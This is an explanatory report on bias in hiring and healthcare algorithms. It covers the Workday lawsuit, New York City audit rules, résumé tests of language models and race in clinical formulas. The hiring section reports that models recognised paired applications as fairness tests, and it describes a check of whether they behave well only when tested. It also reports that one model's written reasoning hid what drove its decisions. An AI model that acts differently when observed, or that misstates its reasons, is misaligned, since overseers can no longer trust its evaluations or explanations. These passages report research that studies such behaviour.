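On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. A class generally includes everyone who fits its definition, even if they don't sign up. Workday responded with two filings on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one, it opposes the classes, which it says would cover millions of applicants and hundreds of employers. In the other, it asks Lin to break up the age collective, which would leave its 15,000 members to sue separately. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

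Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the case concerns three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and that each customer configures them for itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. This point is important, but applicants can't see which features an employer has switched on, so that evidence would have to come from Workday and its customers.

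Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used one of the features and from nearly 500 that didn't. This weakens the inference from rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the features make no difference. Showing that would require comparing how often similar older and younger applicants got through with the features on and off.

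That comparison may be difficult. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained don't include it. Showing disparate impact requires counting people by group, and leaving a characteristic out of the data makes the counting harder without removing the proxies for it. The company also says it tests its products rigorously to confirm they don't harm protected groups. To test for harm by age, it would need to know or estimate applicants' ages, and the results would be useful evidence for one side or the other.

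### New York City's published audits

Courts examine screening software only if someone sues, after the software may already have harmed people. Few people have sued, and experts told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that one reason may be that applicants often don't know an employer is using the software. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is meant to address both problems. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

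The auditor calculates the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combined ratios would expose the third program above, which passed on sex and race separately. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. But the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could then use the figure in a lawsuit. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, so it would not test two of the main claims against Workday.

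Compliance appears to be low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace a person's judgement or substantially assist it. Under the city's rules, that means the tool's output must outweigh every other criterion or be able to overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. A company that says its recruiters make the real decision can choose to publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether it has a good reason for doing so.

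The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that failed to comply. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, which is not surprising because candidates can't complain about an undisclosed tool unless they know about it. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they won't deter employers who don't expect the city to check.

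Audits could warn employers early and give applicants figures they can't otherwise get. But even with better enforcement, only the lawsuit would test whether a criterion is necessary for the job.

### Federal retreat and new state rules

The federal government has largely stopped bringing this kind of case. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Its stated reason is that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. The concern has some merit, since an employer worried about the four-fifths rule could be tempted to choose people by group to meet the ratio. But that would be illegal, and the lawful response is to drop criteria that the job doesn't require.

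The EEOC then moved to close its open disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. A year earlier, it had filed a brief supporting Mobley. The order can't repeal a law Congress passed, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley's case shows. But they have lost the help of an agency that could investigate employers and demand records, which matters most to people who can't pay for a lawyer and an expert.

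Several states have gone in the opposite direction:

- **California** applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated systems in October 2025. The rules cover proxies for protected characteristics, treat some vendors as the employer's agents and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, and how well, so testing can help in its defence.
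- **Illinois** has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating, whatever they intended. They may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must tell people when they use AI in these decisions.
- **Colorado** passed a broader law in 2024 and later postponed it. In March 2026, HR Dive described it as due to take effect at the end of June and to require employers who use high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. The federal government criticised it in another executive order, in December 2025, which set out to challenge state AI laws.
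- **Connecticut** has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills.

California's and Illinois's rules address problems that the Workday case exposed, such as the vendor's responsibility and the use of proxies. They don't settle how much inequality is too much or which criteria a job requires. Courts will still have to decide both questions for each employer and tool, and they will need data on applicants that many employers don't collect.

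## Résumé tests: language models choosing between identical applicants

The plaintiffs in the Workday lawsuit lack the data to compare similar applicants of different ages. Researchers avoid this problem with paired tests, in which they invent the applicants and vary only a detail such as the name. Economists have long run similar tests on employers, and researchers now run them on language models.

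In one résumé test, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by about as many percentage points as large US employers do. Most of the later models in the same test slightly favoured black-sounding names, and the rest showed no clear gap.

### How employers treat the same applications

The main human baseline is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), by Kline, Rose and Walters. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Most jobs received four pairs, and each pair had one distinctively black name and one distinctively white name. Their later paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), defines a name as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who have it are of one race. The economists assigned schooling and work history at random, so the two applicants in a pair were not identical,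 but the differences averaged out over thousands of pairs.

Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A black-sounding name lowered the chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for black applicants. Two earlier experiments in *Audits as Evidence* (2019) had found gaps of 3.1 and 2.6 points. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The most racially biased fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost.

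### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this experiment for 14 language models. They took 6,006 real job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, with both applicants in a pair identical in education, work history, age and gender. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

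GPT-3.5 said yes only to the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only to the black-named one in 443. In the other 22,628 pairs both applicants got the same answer, so those pairs don't affect the gap:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, about 698 of the 1,396 split pairs should fall on each side. Chance would rarely shift that number by more than 40, but the actual count differs by 255.

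Gao and colleagues write that this gap exceeds the human one, which they put at 1.6 points among applicants to the same employer, after adjusting for occupation. But it is about the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report as their main result. The comparison is rough because GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants, while employers contacted only 24%. A two-point gap therefore means that GPT-3.5 rejected roughly 10% of black-named applicants and 8% of white-named ones.

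The table shows eight of the 14 models. A positive gap means the model favoured white-sounding or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap that chance could explain. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of black-white pairs in which the two applicants got different answers.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Pairs answered differently |
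|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16* | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

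None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are weak after allowing for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models with results for gender favoured women.

A small average gap can hide many unequal decisions. GPT-oss-120b had almost no race gap, but it treated the two applicants in a pair differently twice as often as GPT-3.5 did. Its decisions went against black-named and white-named applicants about equally often, so they cancelled out in the average. Some of these differences may be random variation in the model's answers rather than a reaction to race. But an applicant who is rejected while an identical one gets an interview is unlikely to be reassured that the errors balance out.

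Gao and colleagues think that developers' later rounds of training, which steer a model's behaviour, first reversed the bias and then shrank it. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it. The "before" side of the comparison is a single model, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites research from 2023 that already found favouritism towards women and minorities. Many of the models are also the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, though an employer with thousands of applications might well choose those.

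The answer format may also matter. Every answer was a single word, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that the GPT-5 family can do before answering. An employer who leaves it on might get different results. The paper does not explain why GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the instructions were the same.

### Why other tests disagree

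In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan reported a strong bias in the opposite direction. According to Webster's summary in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the models they tested preferred white-associated names in 85% of tests, and black men did worst. But they studied retrieval models, which turn a résumé and a job advertisement into lists of numbers and measure how similar the two are. These models don't weigh up an applicant in words, and they may never have had the training that teaches chatbots to avoid discrimination. The 85% also measures how often a preference appeared rather than its size, so it can't be compared with a gap of two points.

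An and colleagues (2025) found that several language models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to black men. Reporting results only by race or only by gender would partly hide this pattern.

Webster's own audit covered eight public chatbots and found no single direction of bias. For a human resources job, Google's faster Gemini model scored a résumé about 15 points lower with a white man's name than with no name, and about 5 points lower with a black man's. Other models gave named applicants higher scores than nameless ones. The audit used only three résumés, so its results for particular groups may not hold for other jobs.

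Its more useful finding is that the faster version of Grok, which looked almost free of bias for two of the three résumés, barely distinguished between applicants with different backgrounds. A model that can't tell applicants apart will treat them equally, but employers have no reason to use it. When Webster had this version of Grok score all three résumés for the human resources job, it gave 92 to the suitable applicant, 92 to one with a background in bank call centres and 89 to a finance manager. ChatGPT gave the same three 83, 61 and 24.

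The way a test poses its question can also create or hide a bias. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine models to compare résumés with the same qualifications. When the models could not declare a tie, they overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. In this forced choice, the selection ratio against applicants with Anglo-Australian cues was 0.39, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one for at least 94% of the pairs, and the apparent bias disappeared.

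Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models from 2026 the same 12 job applications under many names. The models shortlisted Black-named applicants 0.2 points less often than white-named ones, a difference that chance could explain, and no other racial or gender gap was reliable either. When the models ranked applicants, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference measured. An employer could remove this advantage by running the ranking several times and shuffling the list each time.

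When shown four identical applications with different names, the models also described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, without any hint. To check whether the models behave well only when they detect a test, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality. The models then did so unprompted only 2% of the time, and there was still no racial gap in hiring. This is fairly good evidence against concealed bias, at least for these five models and for race signalled by names.

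Results from outside the United States vary too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. All five models scored women higher, though chance could explain the gap for one of them. In India, according to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), one study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

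### Dialect, languages and hobbies

A name is only one sign of a person's background, and developers know that researchers test it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models such as GPT-4 short texts in African American English or standard American English, with no names or mention of race, and asked about the writer. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the text was the only evidence, they convicted these speakers in about 69% of cases, compared with 62% for speakers of standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 28% of speakers of African American English and 23% of the others.

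When the researchers asked the same models openly about black people, the answers were much more positive. Training on human feedback had apparently taught the models to avoid racist statements without removing the association with dialect. The percentages don't predict real verdicts, because no court decides cases on one sentence of text. They do show that a model that passes a test with names can still fail one with dialect.

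The models in that study are now old. In 2025 Bui and colleagues ran a related test with German dialects on newer models and again found bias against dialect speakers in the models' decisions. In their test, though, the bias was stronger when the text openly called someone a dialect speaker, so models can discriminate even when the cue isn't hidden. The 2026 tests of names don't show whether current models still penalise African American English, and Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their own results may not apply to dialect. The risk is probably greater in interviews than in résumés, because most people write résumés in formal language.

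Languages and hobbies on a résumé can also reveal ethnicity. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. One version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Tamil and classical Indian dance. Models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. Across 18 models, applicants with Chinese and Caucasian cues tended to rank highest, and those with Malay and Indian cues lowest.

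Some of these details could matter for a job, since a robotics club may suggest technical interest. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only the stated language differed, for jobs that had no language requirement. The résumé listing Chinese still won most often in all four models. The differences were modest, with the best-treated and worst-treated groups' win rates six or seven percentage points apart on average in direct comparisons.

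Chen and Xiao kept the languages identical and varied only the descriptions of community work and interests. Models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. Yet when they scored applicants one at a time, any shared ethnic difference was below 0.13 points out of 100. So showing that a model can recognise someone's background doesn't prove that it discriminates.

### Is a reversed gap a fault or a correction?

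Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair. People expect two applicants with the same record to get the same answer, and a white man who loses an interview because of his name has the same complaint as a black man who loses one because of his. Kline and colleagues point out that under US civil rights law, an employer influenced by an applicant's perceived race or sex has treated that person unequally. The law makes no exception for well-meant preferences.

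One can also argue that the reversed gap corrects for discrimination elsewhere in hiring. Black applicants still lose about two contacts per hundred applications at large companies, so a model that favours them by two points would roughly offset this if the same applicants later faced biased managers. Identical records may also not reflect identical ability, since someone who built the same career despite discrimination may be the stronger candidate. Webster cites an experiment in which black graduates of elite universities got only as many callbacks as white graduates of much less selective ones.

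This argument has some force for race, but the gaps in these tests would be a poor remedy. Nearly half of the lost contacts come from a fifth of the firms, and a model has no information about which firms' managers are biased, so it would introduce bias at fair employers. The argument is even weaker for gender, since US employers in the experiment treated men and women equally on average. In Japan, the models favoured women for jobs as nurses and secretaries as well as managers, and most strongly for secretaries. Women's low share of management posts there, about 11%, might justify only the preference in management jobs.

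The size and direction of the gap also depend on the model and the surrounding wording. In Singapore, Malay and Indian women were near the bottom. Nobody decided that any of these groups should gain or lose by a given amount, so applicants have nobody to hold responsible for the preference in the software. An employer that wants to correct for past discrimination should openly choose a lawful measure that it can defend, such as recruiting more widely.

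### Three ways to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to delete the name. In the Japanese test this removed nearly all of the advantage for women, but it was bound to, because the two applications differed only in the name. Real applicants also differ in their languages, hobbies and colleges, which can still reveal who they are. Replacing the name with a privacy label also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the applications.

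A second remedy is to tell the model to be fair. The Japanese researchers told the models to ignore names and gender completely, but the gap barely changed. Instructions worked better at first in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). With four different fairness instructions, the models tested showed almost no bias on simple versions of the task.

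Then they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Even with the fairness instructions still in place, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of black and female applicants. With Meta's details, three commercial models favoured black applicants by 6 to 9 points, and removing the company's phrases about diversity made little difference. Letting the models reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it came back when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

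Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Tan and colleagues found that asking models for reasons didn't reliably reduce bias.

The third remedy changes the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these over texts about black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, u, that stands for race. The product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far an activation v lies along that direction. They then moved every activation to the midpoint b between the two groups:

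v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose texts about one group average 4 along this direction and texts about the other average −2, so the midpoint is 1. An applicant at 3.5 and another at −1 both move to 1, and the rest of the model's activations for each applicant stay the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the model, which left much less information about either for later steps to use.

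They tested the method on four open models, using the realistic details that had made the instructions fail. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The method also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as Morehouse, where Derek Mobley studied. Three of the models lost about 1 point or less on a general knowledge test, while the fourth lost 3.7.

| Remedy | In simple tests | With realistic detail | Who can use it |
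|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the name | Removes the gap, since the applications become identical | Languages, hobbies and colleges still give clues | Any employer |
| Instruct the model to be fair | Worked in one study, failed in another | Gaps of up to 12 points | Any employer |
| Edit the activations | Changed decisions little where there was no bias | Gaps below 2.5 points | Only those with access to the model's internals |

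Editing looks like the best of the three, but an employer who rents a closed model can't edit it, so the developer would have to. Karvonen and Marks tested only black and white applicants, and only men and women. They also mostly left out job descriptions, which any real screening would include. Nobody has shown that the same edit would work for age or disability, where the relevant facts overlap much more with experience.

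A model can pass every paired test and still select groups at very different rates. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on about 10,000 real applications, with names removed and the models instructed not to judge people by protected traits. The selection rate of the lowest-scoring racial group was between 64% and 81% of the highest group's, and for eight of the nine models it was below four-fifths. With GPT-4o, Asian applicants did best and Native Americans worst.

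These were different people with different qualifications, so the gaps don't prove that the models reacted to race. But Eightfold's own hiring model had a ratio of 0.96 on the same applications and was more accurate, which suggests that qualifications don't explain everything. The authors all work for Eightfold, which sells that model. They measured accuracy by whether employers had interviewed or hired the person, so a model could score well by repeating employers' past mistakes.

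### When people see the recommendation

Employers often answer concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 people who acted as recruiters and chose among equally qualified candidates of different races. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose each group about equally often. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

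The judge in Dane County departed from the risk score's recommendation far more often than that. This may be because the judge had other evidence besides the score, whereas these participants were choosing among about equally good candidates, so following the advice seemed to have no downside. The participants also had no stake in the job. Professional recruiters might be more careful, or they might have less time for each application. Taking a test of unconscious associations first made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job, which only partly addresses the problem.

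AI can also interview job applicants without recommending any of them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a field experiment with a recruitment firm that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire.

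Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work and were 17% more likely to still be there after a month. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results. Transcripts show that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the job, which may partly explain the better results. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and those with lower test scores were especially likely to. This is evidence against the idea that people always want to deal with a human, though a human still made the hiring decisions.

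The experiment compared ways of collecting information, so it doesn't show that an AI system would choose fairly among the people it interviewed. It covered one type of job in one country, and applicants mostly needed to show that they could speak to customers. An employer in a place with strong dialect differences would need to test a model on the same answers spoken in different dialects before letting it score the recordings.

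## A US care programme that used cost to measure illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run care management programmes for people with complex illnesses. Patients in these programmes get help from dedicated nurses, extra appointments with their regular doctor and better coordination of their treatment. The extra care is expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets it.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these programs and found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but hospitals used predicted cost to measure how ill people were. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

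### Why cost seemed a reasonable target

A hospital wants to enrol the patients who would benefit most. It can't observe the benefit in advance, so it assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, because no single number captures every aspect of health.

Cost is much easier to measure than illness because insurance claims record it. Sicker people also generally cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar tools.

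The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who saw the score with other information and considered whether to enrol them.

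Spending depends on both how ill people are and how much care they get. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists and higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting transport, time off work or childcare. Doctors may also treat black patients differently, and black patients may trust doctors less. In a trial the paper cites, black patients were more likely to accept recommended preventive care if they had been randomly assigned a black doctor.

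### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose two people have the same four chronic conditions. Patient A, who is white, sees specialists regularly. Patient B, who is black, can't easily leave work and often misses appointments. The hospital offers a place in its care programme to anyone whose care is predicted to cost more than $11,500.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
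| Predicted cost next year | $12,000 | $10,200 |
| Actual cost next year | $12,000 | $10,200 |
| Place if cost is the target | Yes | No |
| Place if the target is four or more conditions | Yes | Yes |

Both predictions are exactly right, but only A gets help. If each additional condition adds $1,800 to a patient's costs, B has to develop a fifth condition before the software gives him the same score as A. B may also need the extra nurse more than A does, because he has been getting less care.

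### How much sicker black patients were

Researchers usually have to study commercial algorithms from outside, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

At the score that triggered automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. These measurements are stronger evidence than a count of diagnoses, which could partly reflect how doctors fill in records.

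The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure is better understood as a measure of the gap than as what a fair algorithm would achieve, though people often cite it as the latter. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no formula can know in advance, and it brought in only black patients, leaving out sick white patients below the threshold.

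The researchers got a more realistic figure by training their own algorithms on the same kind of data, again without race. The algorithms differed only in what they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7%, nearly twice the share, when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

### Why ordinary checks missed the fault

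This algorithm's formula did not use race, and its predictions were equally good for each group. A developer worried about racial bias would probably check those two things first.

Whether a score R is calibrated depends on which outcome, Y, someone checks it against. With E for the average, calibration between the races means:

E[Y | R, black] = E[Y | R, white]

The score is roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, the following year's care cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the score is not calibrated for the number of chronic conditions, since black patients averaged 4.8 and white patients 3.8 at the same score. Checking a score against its target can't reveal that the target is wrong. A score calibrated for arrests, for example, may not be calibrated for crime.

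Adding race to the inputs would have changed little, because costs at each score were already nearly equal across races. More data or a better statistical method would not have helped either, because even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked patient A above patient B.

Doctors reviewed most of the cases but corrected little of the bias. The researchers compared the patients the hospital enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with those that several simulated selection methods would have chosen for the same number of places.

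| How the places are filled | Black share |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores, at the actual enrolment rates | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% |

Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors made up for a small part of the bias. This may overstate the doctors' effect, since by the paper's own test chance could easily explain the difference between 18.3% and 19.2%. Doctors saw one patient at a time, but the unfairness appears only when someone compares many patients with the same score.

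### The retrained version

The researchers told the manufacturer what they had found, and it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then built a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

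This measure somewhat favours the new version, because health was part of what that version predicted. Still, changing one decision produced a large improvement, and the software didn't need data on anyone's race.

The best target to predict depends on what the programme is for, which is a moral question. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the researchers' cost formula accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the formula that predicted chronic conditions. An insurer that only wants to find expensive patients would therefore do worse with the second formula. But these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so even that insurer might do better to predict avoidable hospital costs than total costs.

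Illness is an imperfect target too. A simple count of conditions gives mild high blood pressure and heart failure equal weight, and it can miss undiagnosed conditions in patients who rarely see a doctor. The sickest patients are also not always the ones an extra nurse can help most. The triage score proposed after the Utah bail trial addresses a similar problem by predicting what difference a decision would make, but a hospital would need good evidence on the programme's effects to build a similar score.

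### A kidney formula that did use race

Doctors long used a kidney formula with the opposite fault. Healthy kidneys remove a waste product called creatinine from the blood. Doctors use a patient's creatinine level, age and sex to calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function.

A widely used 2009 formula for estimating kidney function from creatinine levels multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was black. In the studies behind it, black participants had better measured kidney function on average than others with the same creatinine level. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, an article on the US veterans' health service, some researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, but others later questioned that explanation.

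The adjustment mattered most near a threshold. In the United States, patients can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a white patient and a black patient of the same age and sex have identical blood tests, and the formula gives both 18 before any adjustment. The white patient's waiting time can start because her result stays at 18. The adjustment raises the black patient's result to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so she doesn't qualify until her unadjusted result falls to about 17.3.

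The adjustment also reduced referrals to kidney specialists, according to *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a guidance letter from the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services.

Two US kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020, and a new formula without race came out in September 2021. In June 2022 the national transplant network told hospitals to use race-free estimates for all new registrations, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* recounts. This did not help black patients already on the list, who might have joined it years earlier under the new formula. So a further rule, in force from January 2023, required transplant centres to find these patients and restore the waiting time they had lost.

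*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 black patients at one centre were eligible for a correction, and 109 of them had received one by April 2024. They gained 2.7 years on average, and one gained 21 years. Another 104 did not receive one because the centre lacked the laboratory records it needed. The correction came too late for 26 patients who had already received a transplant and nine who had died.

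The patients who gained no time were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis. A correction that relies on old test results is least useful to people who saw few doctors before their kidneys failed. This resembles the problem with cost, since in both cases the records contained less about people who had received less care.

The main objection to removing race was that it could make the estimates less accurate. When Inker and colleagues tested the formulas against measured kidney function in 2021, the old formula overestimated it by a median of 3.7 units in black people and 0.5 in others. The new formula underestimated it by 3.6 units in black people and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The typical error for black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, while the estimates for everyone else became less accurate.

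An estimate that is too low can also do harm, because doctors may reduce the dose of a drug, withhold it, or reject a healthy person as a kidney donor. An estimate that is too high for other patients can delay their treatment. But an adjustment that is right for the average black patient may be badly wrong for a particular one, and "black" or "non-black" is a crude way to describe anyone's body. For transplants, the case for the new formula is strong because the old error kept people off the list. Where precision matters a great deal, doctors can get a more accurate estimate by measuring a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, along with creatinine.

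The kidney formula included race as an input that raised some patients' results, so removing it was a sensible remedy. The same change could not have fixed the care programme's algorithm, which had never used race.

### The federal rule on patient care tools

Obermeyer and colleagues published an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* in 2021 to help organisations find badly chosen targets. Organisations that follow it list their algorithms, write down what each one should ideally predict, and compare this with what it actually predicts. They then check whether the scores mean the same thing for each group when measured against the ideal target. This check would have exposed the fault in the care programme, but organisations don't have to use the playbook.

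US law has concentrated more on inputs. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 HHS published a rule that applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI. The text in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has three parts:

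- hospitals and insurers must not discriminate through their use of these tools;
- they must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected trait;
- they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The general ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. The HHS Office for Civil Rights gave the old kidney formula as an example. A hospital could stop using it, or make sure that black patients who would otherwise qualify don't lose referrals or places on the transplant list.

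The rule fits the care programme's algorithm less well. A hospital would probably have to identify the algorithm because it uses age and sex, but these inputs would give the hospital little reason to check for racial bias. The second and third duties might not apply at all to a similar tool that used only diagnoses and past costs. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the rule does not directly address implicit bias, which the firm considers a major source of bias in medical AI. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination* (La Cava et al., 2025) uses a simulation to illustrate how hard the rule is to interpret and follow, and proposes a standard guide for health systems.

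The rule is still in force in December 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. This change matters more for algorithms that don't use race, because the department will now treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

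LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, points out that this change applies only to Title VI. But the Section 1557 regulation also requires hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, so the change removes one of the clearest grounds for challenging a neutral formula that harms black patients. Section 1557's own ban on discrimination remains, and after the Justice Department made a similar change, Rosenbaum (2026), a professor of health law, argued that disparate impact is a core feature of Section 1557 too. If she is right, a cost formula could be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate, but it is unclear whether HHS or the courts would agree.

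Patients can do little about this themselves. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so patients depended on the government to act. Job applicants such as Derek Mobley can still bring such claims under employment law.

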